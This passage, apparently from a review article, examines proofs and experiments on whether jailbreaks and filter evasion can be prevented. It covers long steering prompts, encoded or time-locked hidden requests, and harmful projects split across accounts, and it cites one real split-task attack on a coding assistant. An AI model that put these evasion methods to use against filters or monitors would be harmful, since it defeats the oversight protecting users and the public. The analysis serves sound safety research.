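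Some of the human errors came from flaws in the test pictures. The attack had turned some pictures into convincing images of something else and made others too ambiguous to recognise, so their original labels no longer fitted. The team judged 727 pictures invalid for these reasons. Without them, the model's accuracy rose to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The model is therefore closer to human performance than its headline score suggests, but still well short of it.

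The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the three people. Bartoldson and colleagues caution that their figures don't show how people would do under an attack aimed at them. An equivalent attack on a person would need a copy of that person's brain to experiment on. Earlier studies they cite found that small changes designed to fool robust networks can fool people too. Human vision shows that a physical system can withstand most of the attacks that defeat current networks, but not that one can withstand attacks designed specifically for it. The work of Bubeck and colleagues also shows that a robust system could exist without being practical to train.

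Humans are a less encouraging example with language, because con artists regularly deceive people. Organisations manage this risk without needing employees who can't be deceived. For example, a company may require a second signature on large payments. This form of containment works even if the first employee is fooled.

### Certified robustness

A better attack can overturn a good test result, but it can't overturn a proof. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. One such method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the size of the change that the answer is certain to survive as

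R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

R is a distance in pixel space, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two most common labels among the noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a label with a large lead in one must also be the most common in the other.

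If σ is 0.5 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the two most common labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that allows a change of about 1.2% in each colour value. RobustBench permits an attacker to change every value by 3%, which is well beyond that limit. More noise can increase R, but it makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which reduces p_a. The software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

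Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), found that the formula can't be improved if all we know about the classifier is how it responds to noise. The method works with networks of any size because the proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. But the guarantee covers only changes within the distance R. A slight rotation of the picture can alter many pixels and exceed that distance, though a person would see the same cat.

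The text versions have the same limitation. SmoothLLM uses random character changes instead of noise, while Kumar and colleagues' procedure, often called erase-and-check, guards only against added tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a ten-token request. Erase-and-check covers all of them, provided that the filter catches the original request. These make up only one in 10^50 of the 10^150 possible 30-token prompts. Most of the others are gibberish, but some are translations or rewordings of the same request.

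Small changes also affect meaning more in text than in images. Altering every pixel by 1% almost never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. A certificate that a classifier's label won't change under small edits is useful only if the correct label doesn't change either. Kumar and colleagues avoid part of this problem by certifying only harmful requests, since a harmful request usually remains harmful when someone adds text to it.

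### From pixels to prompts

An attacker can't change a token by 1%, so a program that searches for adversarial text can't follow the gradient in small steps as it would with pixels. This makes the search harder but isn't reliable protection. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation to defeat an image defense that had also replaced smooth pixel values with discrete codes.

More importantly, jailbreaks have no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, as Rando and colleagues note. The results on concentration and smoothing concern failures close to a given input, so they are largely irrelevant to jailbreaks. But without a limit, a language model also has to withstand a much wider range of attacks than those image researchers have failed to stop. The record on images is therefore good reason to doubt that training alone will make a model refuse every harmful request, even though the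 theorems don't prove that it can't.

A language model can also refuse to answer, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with a "don't know" option could escape their theorem. If a model refused more than half of all possible prompts, most of which are gibberish, their argument would apply to the smaller region, the prompts that the model answers. It would then imply at most that many legitimate requests lie close to a refusal, which is a problem of false positives. It wouldn't imply that harmful requests lie close to an answer. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem could still imply this if prompts were concentrated and the model answered more than a tiny share of harmful ones. Refusal also lets an attacker disrupt a service by planting text that makes an assistant refuse its user's legitimate work.

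Other options depend on the product around the model. An assistant can ask its user to confirm an unusual instruction, and a provider can log failed attempts and close accounts. Image researchers deliberately give defenders no credit for making attacks slower or more difficult in such ways. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This rule makes sense for a classifier that an attacker can download, and for an open-weight language model. On a hosted service, a defence that raises the number of attempts needed from ten to 100,000 could stop most attackers, even if it scored zero under the rules of image research. The failure to secure image classifiers is much weaker evidence about whether a model can be secured against attackers with a limited number of attempts.

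Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, so the pessimists' argument applies to them directly, not just by analogy. An attacker can alter a picture's pixels in small steps, as with a classifier, and can use the gradient to choose the changes if the model's parameters are public. Filters for suspicious wording may miss the attack, because the picture needn't contain any words.

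## Proofs that some prompt can always override a model's training

Most of the theorems about image classifiers concern small changes to a given picture. Several researchers have tried to prove the broader claim that some prompt will make a language model misbehave, however its developer trains it. Such a proof would mean that no product that relies on training alone could meet the total standard. The first of the four attempts below describes a mechanism that works on at least one real model. All four depend on assumptions that may not hold for a commercial product, and one proves a statement that has little to do with harmful prompts.

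### Shifting the odds with a longer prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

P is the probability the model gives to a stretch of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities its bad and good components would give it, and α is the bad component's share before anyone enters a prompt. The idea is that the training data came from many sources, some polite and some abusive, and the model uses the prompt to infer which kind of text it is continuing. Safety training makes α small, but the theorem shows that, if the model really is such a mixture, a small α isn't enough to stop every prompt from overriding that training.

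Suppose α is one in a million, and an attacker builds a prompt from sentences that the bad component is 100 times as likely to produce as the good one. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by 100.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, bad to good | Chance that the bad component produces the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
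| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

If further training made the bad component another million times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

The theorem scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and makes three assumptions:

- The bad component has some weight, so α is greater than zero.
- The bad component stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.
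- The two components stay distinguishable. Each new sentence drawn from the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average. (In the example, β is about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.)

Then, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

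With ε = 0.1, the example gives 3.8, so four sentences are enough. To prove this, Wolf and colleagues draw the prompt from the bad component. Each sentence raises the log odds by more than β on average, and at least one sequence of sentences must raise them by at least the average. If that sequence is long enough, it outweighs any starting odds.

The same reasoning applies to some common defences. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour forces the attacker to write more, roughly in proportion to its length. If the deployer generates n answers and releases only the best-behaved one, the prompt length guaranteed to work grows by (log n)/β sentences, which is one sentence in the example for n = 100. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals are evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

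Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model with safety training. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and drew prompts from the copy. The original model began producing disagreeable sentences after about three sentences of prompting, as their estimates of α and β implied. A standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated β for a version without safety training and found it five times smaller. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

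The theorem depends mainly on its second assumption. A finite probability of showing a behaviour isn't enough for the result to apply, although the paper's abstract says it is. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and produces a rude sentence 1% of the time has a finite probability of being rude, but no prompt can raise that probability above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply because the model has no component that is reliably rude. The chance of n rude sentences in a row is 0.01^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a component that is always rude can't have any fixed positive share of the mixture.

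Real models do respond to their prompts, and the Llama experiment suggests that the mixture is a reasonable approximation for some attitudes. But a model might also process a page of abuse and then decline to add to it. If training made it do so reliably enough, the model would have no persistently bad component. Wolf and colleagues leave open how closely real models fit the mixture. They also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the next sentence, so it does not extend to pages of accurate technical instructions.

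### Harmful answers that survive training

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) begin their argument with the training data. They split a prompt into a concept (what the user wants to know about) and a query (how the user asks). A jailbreak changes the query but keeps the concept.

Their first theorem concerns a model before safety training. If a share h of the prompts in the data concern harmful concepts, then

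average error on harmful prompts ≤ (1/h) · (average error on the training data + ϱ).

"Error" is the distance between the model's answers and those in the world it imitates, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ϱ allows for prompts that weren't in the training data. A model that imitates its data well overall must therefore imitate the harmful part fairly well too, unless h is tiny. The developers of Llama 2 classed about 0.2% of their documents as harmful, which Su and colleagues consider far too low. If h were 0.2%, the theorem would be informative only if the sum in brackets was below 0.2%. This matters little, because few people doubt that a model without safety training will produce harmful text.

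The second theorem is about jailbreaks after safety training. For one harmful concept, imagine a list of n possible answers, some harmful and some safe. The model's response to a prompt is then a set of n probabilities that add up to 1, which is a point in a shape called a simplex (a triangle if there are three answers). The model counts as jailbroken if the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. Su and colleagues want p to be small, since an attacker can simply ask about 1/p times. By changing the query, the attacker can move the point up to a distance ε towards the harmful region. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

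1 − κ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and a is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful. κ measures how tightly training concentrates models in the part of the simplex the attacker can't reach. The probability is over models that the training process might produce, not over prompts, so it isn't an attack success rate.

The proof compares volumes, as Shafahi and colleagues did for images. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, half of them harmful, and the threshold p is 10%. Each point in the simplex assigns a probability to every answer. The points that give the harmful answers a combined probability below 10% fill less than 10^−200 of the simplex, so a model placed there at random would almost certainly be open to a jailbreak.

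Safety training, however, is meant to move models into that tiny region rather than place them at random, and κ is enormous if it succeeds. If every model that training could produce lay beyond the attacker's reach, the bound would be zero or negative, and so uninformative. The theorem therefore shows that jailbreaks are likely unless training is extremely good at concentrating models on safe answers, but it doesn't rule out training that good.

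The theorem also assumes that harmful answers remain possible after safety training. Su and colleagues support this by citing experiments in which other researchers got harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing how the software picked tokens. The theorem further assumes the attacker's reach, ε, without showing that any rewording can move a well-trained model that far, which is most of what one would want a theorem to establish. In slides about the paper, Su and colleagues claim impossibility only for "current RLHF-based safety alignment". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on human judgements of its answers.

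They also propose a change to RLHF. Developers normally reward a model for answers that people prefer and penalise it for moving too far from a reference model, an earlier version of itself, so that it remains useful. On a prompt x, training maximises

reward − β · KL(new model's answers to x ‖ reference model's answers to x),

where KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions and β here is the strength of the penalty. The reference model still gives harmful answers to some harmful prompts, so the penalty helps to preserve them. Su and colleagues replace the second x, for harmful prompts only, with a version that begins with a request to follow ethical standards. The new model is then pulled towards the answers that the reference model gives when someone asks it to behave. In theory, this removes any answer that the reference model would never give to the safer prompt, which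 undermines the theorem's own assumption that harmful answers survive.

They tried this on a seven-billion-parameter model, using a simplified form of RLHF. The table gives average attack success rates over 11 methods, one of which was asking directly, and a score for general helpfulness.

| Training | HarmBench | AdvBench (100 prompts) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
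| Standard method | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| Modified method | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

On HarmBench, the modified method did better than the standard one against all 11 attacks, but the improvement depended on the wording of the added request. With the least effective of four wordings, the improvement on HarmBench almost disappeared, and the AdvBench result was slightly worse than with standard training. Adding the request to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe than standard training did. The change takes little effort and seems worth making, but more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded.

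### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any fixed, consistent set of rules rich enough to cover arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST researcher Vassilev (2025) tries to extend this result to guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system will accept. Vassilev concludes that any set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through, whatever kind of AI system it protects.

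The theorem is that, for any checker attached to a policy, there is a true statement for which the checker accepts no proof. Its main assumptions are that the system works by computation and that there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. The second is easy to satisfy if prompts can be any length, because an attacker can keep adding harmless text to a prompt that works.

The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. A program can search through unacceptable prompts and possible proofs until it finds a prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement, and then output that prompt. The program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed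 amount of code, so it is shorter than n bits when n is large enough. If it found such a prompt, its output would contradict the statement, because a program shorter than n bits would have output the prompt. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify the statement for any unacceptable prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

This argument soundly shows that some facts about program length are unprovable, but a filter only has to determine whether a prompt is harmful, not how long a program must be to output it. The proof doesn't show that harmfulness is ever undecidable, and its search program has to go through the unacceptable prompts, which presupposes some way to recognise them. Nor can the theorem imply that every filter lets some harmful prompt through, because a filter that blocks every prompt lets none through. Such a filter is useless, but the theorem doesn't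 require filters to be useful.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length, but it uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap. With a length limit, a complete list of unacceptable prompts exists in principle, though no computer could store it.

Vassilev also makes a more persuasive, informal argument. A policy has finitely many rules, while attackers can hide their intent in endless ways. Some requests, such as one to show how people break banks' encryption, are ambiguous even when nobody is hiding their intent. This is the problem of missing context again, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to write a successful prompt, and advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules, which is sensible whether or not the theorem applies.

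### Defences that rewrite the prompt

A deployer can put a program in front of the model that rewrites dangerous prompts into harmless ones. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no such program can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

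Let f(x) be a score for how harmful the model's response to the prompt x is, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. Let D(x) be the rewritten prompt. The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others are unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it isn't split into separate pieces. Then no continuous D can both leave every safe prompt unchanged (D(x) = x) and turn every prompt into a safe one (f(D(x)) < τ).

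A one-dimensional example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x, and τ = 0.5. The program has to leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the program's output for that prompt isn't safe.

A computer has checked the proofs, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. The obvious objection is that text isn't continuous. Prompts are separate strings with nothing in between, and a program can treat two nearly identical strings completely differently. Bhatt and colleagues themselves show that their theorem needs continuity, using the example of a program that leaves every number below 0.5 alone and replaces all the others with 0.

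Bhatt and colleagues have two replies. The first is that any finite set of harm scores for real prompts can be extended to a continuous function, to which the theorem then applies. But this makes only f continuous. The deployer's program still has to handle only real strings, and its output can change abruptly from one to the next. The second reply is a separate theorem for finite sets of prompts. If a program leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is true but hardly a failure, since the program's purpose is to replace dangerous prompts with harmless ones, as they say themselves. It does mean that monitoring software should log the original prompt, because the rewritten one may contain no trace of the attack.

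The proof also doesn't apply to a product that can refuse prompts, because answering one prompt and refusing a slightly different one is discontinuous. The paper explicitly excludes discontinuous defences, checks on the output, human review and systems that may reject a prompt. It also excludes safety training, so despite its broad title it doesn't address whether a prompt can override a model's training. These exclusions cover most of the safeguards on a commercial model, including the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

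The basic theorem may also be harmless where it does apply. It guarantees a failure at a prompt whose score is exactly τ. If the definition of a safe output allowed scores equal to τ, the program in the example could have all three properties by replacing every number above 0.5 with 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues accept this point and advise deployers to set the threshold where a borderline response is still benign, such as a polite refusal. This is similar to Anthropic's safety margin and has a similar drawback for legitimate users.

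A stronger theorem in the paper shows that a whole region stays above the threshold if G > ℓ(K + 1). Here G is how steeply harm rises at the boundary, ℓ is the most that harm changes per unit of distance as the program moves a prompt, and K limits how far apart the program can push two nearby prompts. The condition requires harm to rise steeply in one direction while the program moves prompts in directions where harm changes little, so it never holds if harm changes equally fast in every direction.

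Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They arranged prompts on a grid according to how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they scored, 66 were above the threshold. They then simulated defences by moving cells around the grid. With one smooth defence, the theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did. However, they had built that defence to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction that reduced harm fastest, so it was unlikely to help much. Other defences could jump to a safer cell. The further they could jump, the fewer cells remained unsafe, and with a reach of eight steps none did. The simulation did not rewrite any prompts, but it illustrates well how much the result depends on continuity.

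### Existence, cost and missing capabilities

The results of Su, Vassilev and Bhatt and their colleagues give no useful upper limit on the effort needed to find a bad prompt, so they don't rule out a product that meets a demanding standard for resisting attackers with a limited budget.

Wolf and colleagues say more about how hard it is to find a prompt that works. With one further assumption, about how much the evidence varies between sentences, they prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad component will work, so an attacker who has that component hardly needs to search. Nobody can extract it from a real model, but their disagreeable copy of Llama 2 was a good enough substitute. An attacker can make such a copy of any open-weight model, but the experiments don't show whether the method would work on a closed one.

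The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof work because the bad component is far more likely to produce them than the good one is. That could make them easy for a classifier on a hosted product to detect. A subtler prompt might avoid detection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

A prompt can't bring out a capability that the model doesn't have. A model that has never learned any chemistry might adopt the persona of a helpful poisoner, but its instructions would probably be wrong. In Wolf and colleagues' formula, the guaranteed length grows without limit as α approaches zero. Su and colleagues assume that the training data contained harmful material, and Vassilev limits the conclusion to systems that contain information worth protecting. Bhatt and colleagues' theorem requires at least one unsafe prompt. They found none for GPT-5-Mini at a threshold of 0.5, so the theorem didn't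 apply.

This makes removing dangerous knowledge from the training data an attractive defence for some subjects, but a user can paste missing facts into the prompt, and a model with strong general reasoning may be able to work out others. For prompt injection, the capability usually can't be removed because legitimate users need it too. For example, an assistant that can't forward invoices won't send one to a thief, but it is useless to anyone who needs an invoice sent.

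## Proofs that filters cannot catch every harmful request

Even if some prompt can always override a model's training, a filter outside the model, such as a classifier, could still block the prompt or the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that filters are appealing because retraining a model is difficult, while a company can add a filter cheaply, even after someone has found a jailbreak in a released product.

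Theorists have given three reasons why filters must miss some harmful requests. A filter can't always determine what a text will do, it can't predict how a user will combine several answers, and it may have too little computing power to uncover a hidden request. The proofs are sound for the filters they describe, but each has a premise that a deployer can weaken, though doing so has drawbacks.

### Undecidable questions about programs

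People often ask models to write computer programs, and a filter may need to determine what a program will do when someone runs it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine even whether a program will finish. Suppose someone had a checker that always answered this question correctly. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish and finishes if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist. A yes-or-no question like this one, which no program can answer correctly in every case, is called undecidable.

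The same difficulty affects questions about harm. A program that runs a harmless calculation and then deletes the user's files will delete them only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always tell whether a program will delete files could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues used it in *LLM Censorship* (2023) to argue that no filter can reliably judge programs by their behaviour. This provides an example of undecidable harm, which Vassilev's argument lacked.

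In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some program can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. They assume that the model can produce any finite text. If no such program exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could correct it with a list of exceptions, and the corrected filter would be a program that decides whether the policy forbids each text.

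However, a filter's designers can choose which mistakes it makes, for example by having it reject everything it can't verify. Given a program that takes no input and behaves the same way every time, the filter could run it for up to a million steps on an isolated machine and accept it only if it finished without attempting to delete a file. This filter never passes a program that deletes files, but it rejects harmless programs that take longer than a million steps. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

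Infinitely many outputs may still be a tiny share of what people ask for, and the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. But Amer and colleagues warn that the blocked outputs could include warnings or remedies that someone needs. They also point out that if the deployer controls the computer that runs the program, there is no need to predict what the program will do, because monitoring software can stop it just before it deletes a file.

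Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and process texts of limited length, but they cite the difficulty of detecting malicious software as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. This comparison leaves room for useful filters, since antivirus software is useful even though identifying computer viruses is also undecidable. In a 2024 version of the paper, they add that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the cases that no filter can verify.

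### Encoded and reworded text

Glukhov and colleagues make a second argument, which does apply to texts of limited length. They require a filter to treat an encrypted recipe for poison like the original, because the two are equally dangerous to someone with the key. Suppose a user can tell the model to encode its answer in any way, and the filter checks only the encoded answer. For any innocent-looking sentence, some code turns a forbidden text into that sentence. A remark about the weather could therefore be a recipe for poison to a user with the right code. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user has must block every answer or none.

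In practice, the user has to give the model the code, usually in the prompt. A filter that checks the prompt and the answer together can find it, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such a filter. Attackers also rarely know the forbidden answer in advance, so they can't design a code that disguises it as a particular remark about the weather. They have to use a general-purpose code, whose output usually looks scrambled. A filter can reject text it can't decode, although this would block some legitimate work with encrypted files and perhaps some questions in less common languages.

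An attacker can also reword a request without using a code. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) observe that the same request can be worded in infinitely many ways, and that a safeguard has to deal with all of them. A program can recognise every even number by its last digit, even though there are infinitely many. Meaning has no such simple test, so a filter may fail to recognise a wording that the model can follow. Goldstein and colleagues recommend making filters more capable as models become more capable. Their argument gives good reason to expect gaps whenever a filter is less capable than its model, but it doesn't prove that a filter must be less capable.

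### Innocent answers that add up

A filter that judged each text correctly could still fail to stop a harmful project. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a user who wants malicious software and requests its parts in separate conversations. Each part has ordinary uses, such as sending a file to another computer, and the user combines them afterwards. The model never produces anything that its developer wanted to withhold, so training it to resist jailbreaks wouldn't help.

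Even if a filter allows only the answers "yes" and "no", a user could in theory extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 16,000 questions. A filter on prompts might well notice such strange questions, but a filter that checks only the answers would have to give the same answer every time to rule this out.

The attacker has to know how to divide the project into separate requests and combine the answers. Every forbidden text consists of letters, but a model that recites the alphabet reveals nothing about the text, because only someone who already knew it could put the letters in order. The danger therefore depends on how much the attacker learns from the answers.

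Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to measure this. They call someone who tries to force a forbidden output a "security adversary", and someone who tries to work out a forbidden fact from permitted outputs an "inferential adversary". For a question with one correct answer, they measure the leak as

p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀),

where p₀ is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no confidence in the correct answer.

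They then had a small model break hazardous multiple-choice questions into innocuous ones, ask a larger, filtered model those questions, and combine the replies. With one small model as the attacker, the average leak on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. The filters flagged this method 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry questions the difference in leakage was smaller and could have been due to chance. Choosing the right answer from a list is far easier than making a weapon. The measure also compares the attacker with the same small model working alone, not with someone using a search engine.

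The 2024 paper also proves that a defence can limit the total leak. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most kε in total, provided that dependencies between the answers add nothing. The paper's example of such a defence gives the real answer with a set probability and otherwise withholds it. Suppose the most revealing answers would leak 0.1 each, and the deployer wants to limit the total to 1 over 1,000 questions. The average leak per question must then be at most 0.001, so the defence has to withhold 99% of answers, including those to honest users. The deployer could apply the defence only to dangerous subjects, but a more general theorem in the paper implies that honest users asking about those subjects lose most when they want much the same information as the attacker.

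The defence sacrifices so much usefulness partly because it ignores the user's earlier questions. A provider that tracks accounts over time can be stricter with questions that add up to something dangerous and answer others normally. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to attackers who split a project across accounts. Its monitor groups similar conversations from different users, adds up weak signs of misuse, and sends the most suspicious groups to a language model for review. In simulated traffic, it caught split cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

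The monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for a provider with millions of users. Still, the approach has worked at least once in practice. Brown and colleagues cite a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding assistant against thirty targets by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

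Tracking reduces privacy and may mistake unrelated people with similar jobs for one attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that such monitoring needs the shared history to succeed, which an attacker can withhold by using identities that nobody can link. An attacker could also divide the questions among several companies' models, or put some to an open-weight model, so that no provider would have the full history.

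### Requests in a sealed box

A provider runs its filter on every request, so it wants the filter to use much less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference, provided that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is like a sealed box that anyone can open by turning a crank a million times. The sender can seal it in a moment. Helpers can't speed up the opening, because each turn has to follow the one before. An inspector with time for only a thousand turns per box can't find out what is inside.

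The original design uses repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n and a starting number r. The solution is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where t sets the difficulty. Other people have to square r, keep the remainder after dividing by n, square that, and so on, t times. The sender can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Nobody can easily calculate that product without knowing p and q.

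For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use an n with hundreds of digits. If t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the sender needs only a few thousand multiplications.

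Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits, which a strict filter might reject, so the researchers hide both in ordinary text. They take a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing randomly between possible words, and let the digits determine the choices. The result looks like any other prompt from that program. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

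### How special the model is

In simplified form, the theorem states that for every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and an attacker such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. This need not be true of every model. Ball and colleagues build one for the proof, with a procedure for recovering the digits and solving the puzzle, and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. A normal model has no such procedure, and ordinary training would be unlikely to create one.

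"Much faster" is also a strict requirement. If the puzzle takes t steps to solve, the proof covers only filters that take fewer than roughly t^ε steps, for some ε below 1. If ε were 0.5, a puzzle of a trillion steps would defeat filters that take fewer than about a million. A filter with 1% of the model's computing power could take ten billion steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, which goes well beyond what they prove.

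The cryptographic assumption is the least doubtful part of the argument. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the factors of n, but decades of experience support the assumption. Some such assumption is necessary, because time-lock puzzles are impossible in the classical random oracle model, an idealised setting in which the main tool is a perfectly random function, as Ananth and Lin (2026) note in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*. A large quantum computer could factor n and solve the puzzle early, but cryptographers have designed other puzzles that may resist quantum attack.

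Ball and colleagues reply that a filter from an outside body with no access to the model's parameters should work for every model, and a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. This argument is persuasive for a regulator that doesn't trust a developer, but it matters less to a developer that only needs a filter for its own model. Ball and colleagues also point out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. Programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network had a flaw that once seemed purely theoretical, and in 2016 thieves used it to take more than $60 million.

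Researchers inspired by the theorem later sent encoded requests to several commercial chatbots. According to Quanta Magazine, the filters let the requests through, and the models decoded and answered them. In the 2026 paper's small tests, encoding also usually helped harmful requests get past two lightweight filters. These results support Goldstein and colleagues' point that a filter can miss what its model can decode. But a better filter could have decoded or rejected these simple codes, so the experiments are weak evidence for the theorem's stronger claim that no fast filter could succeed.

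### Checking answers and enlarging the filter

The theorem about prompts assumes that nothing checks the model's answer. If a hidden request leads the model to write plain instructions for a bomb, an output filter can block them however well the attacker hid the request. But the model has to run before the filter can reject anything, which uses computation, and users must either wait for the whole answer or see some answers cut off partway.

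Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. In a second theorem, they prove that no efficient filter can recognise some kinds of harm, even if it runs for longer than the model. The definition of harm is as artificial as the model, since an output counts as harmful if it conceals a puzzle with harmful contents. Their more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Both a filter and a human expert might have difficulty recognising that harm.

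A provider could also give the filter as much computing power as the model, which removes the difference that the first theorem depends on. This would roughly double the computing power needed for each answer. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would trust a filter that is as powerful as the model. One possible answer is that the filter has a simpler job. It only has to accept or reject, so its developer doesn't have to train it to be helpful.

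Sending only suspicious prompts to the large filter would save money but wouldn't stop this attack, because a quick first check would find nothing suspicious in the prompt. In a variant of the theorem where the model is built to help attackers and contains a secret decryption key, no efficient filter can detect their prompts, however much larger than the model it is.

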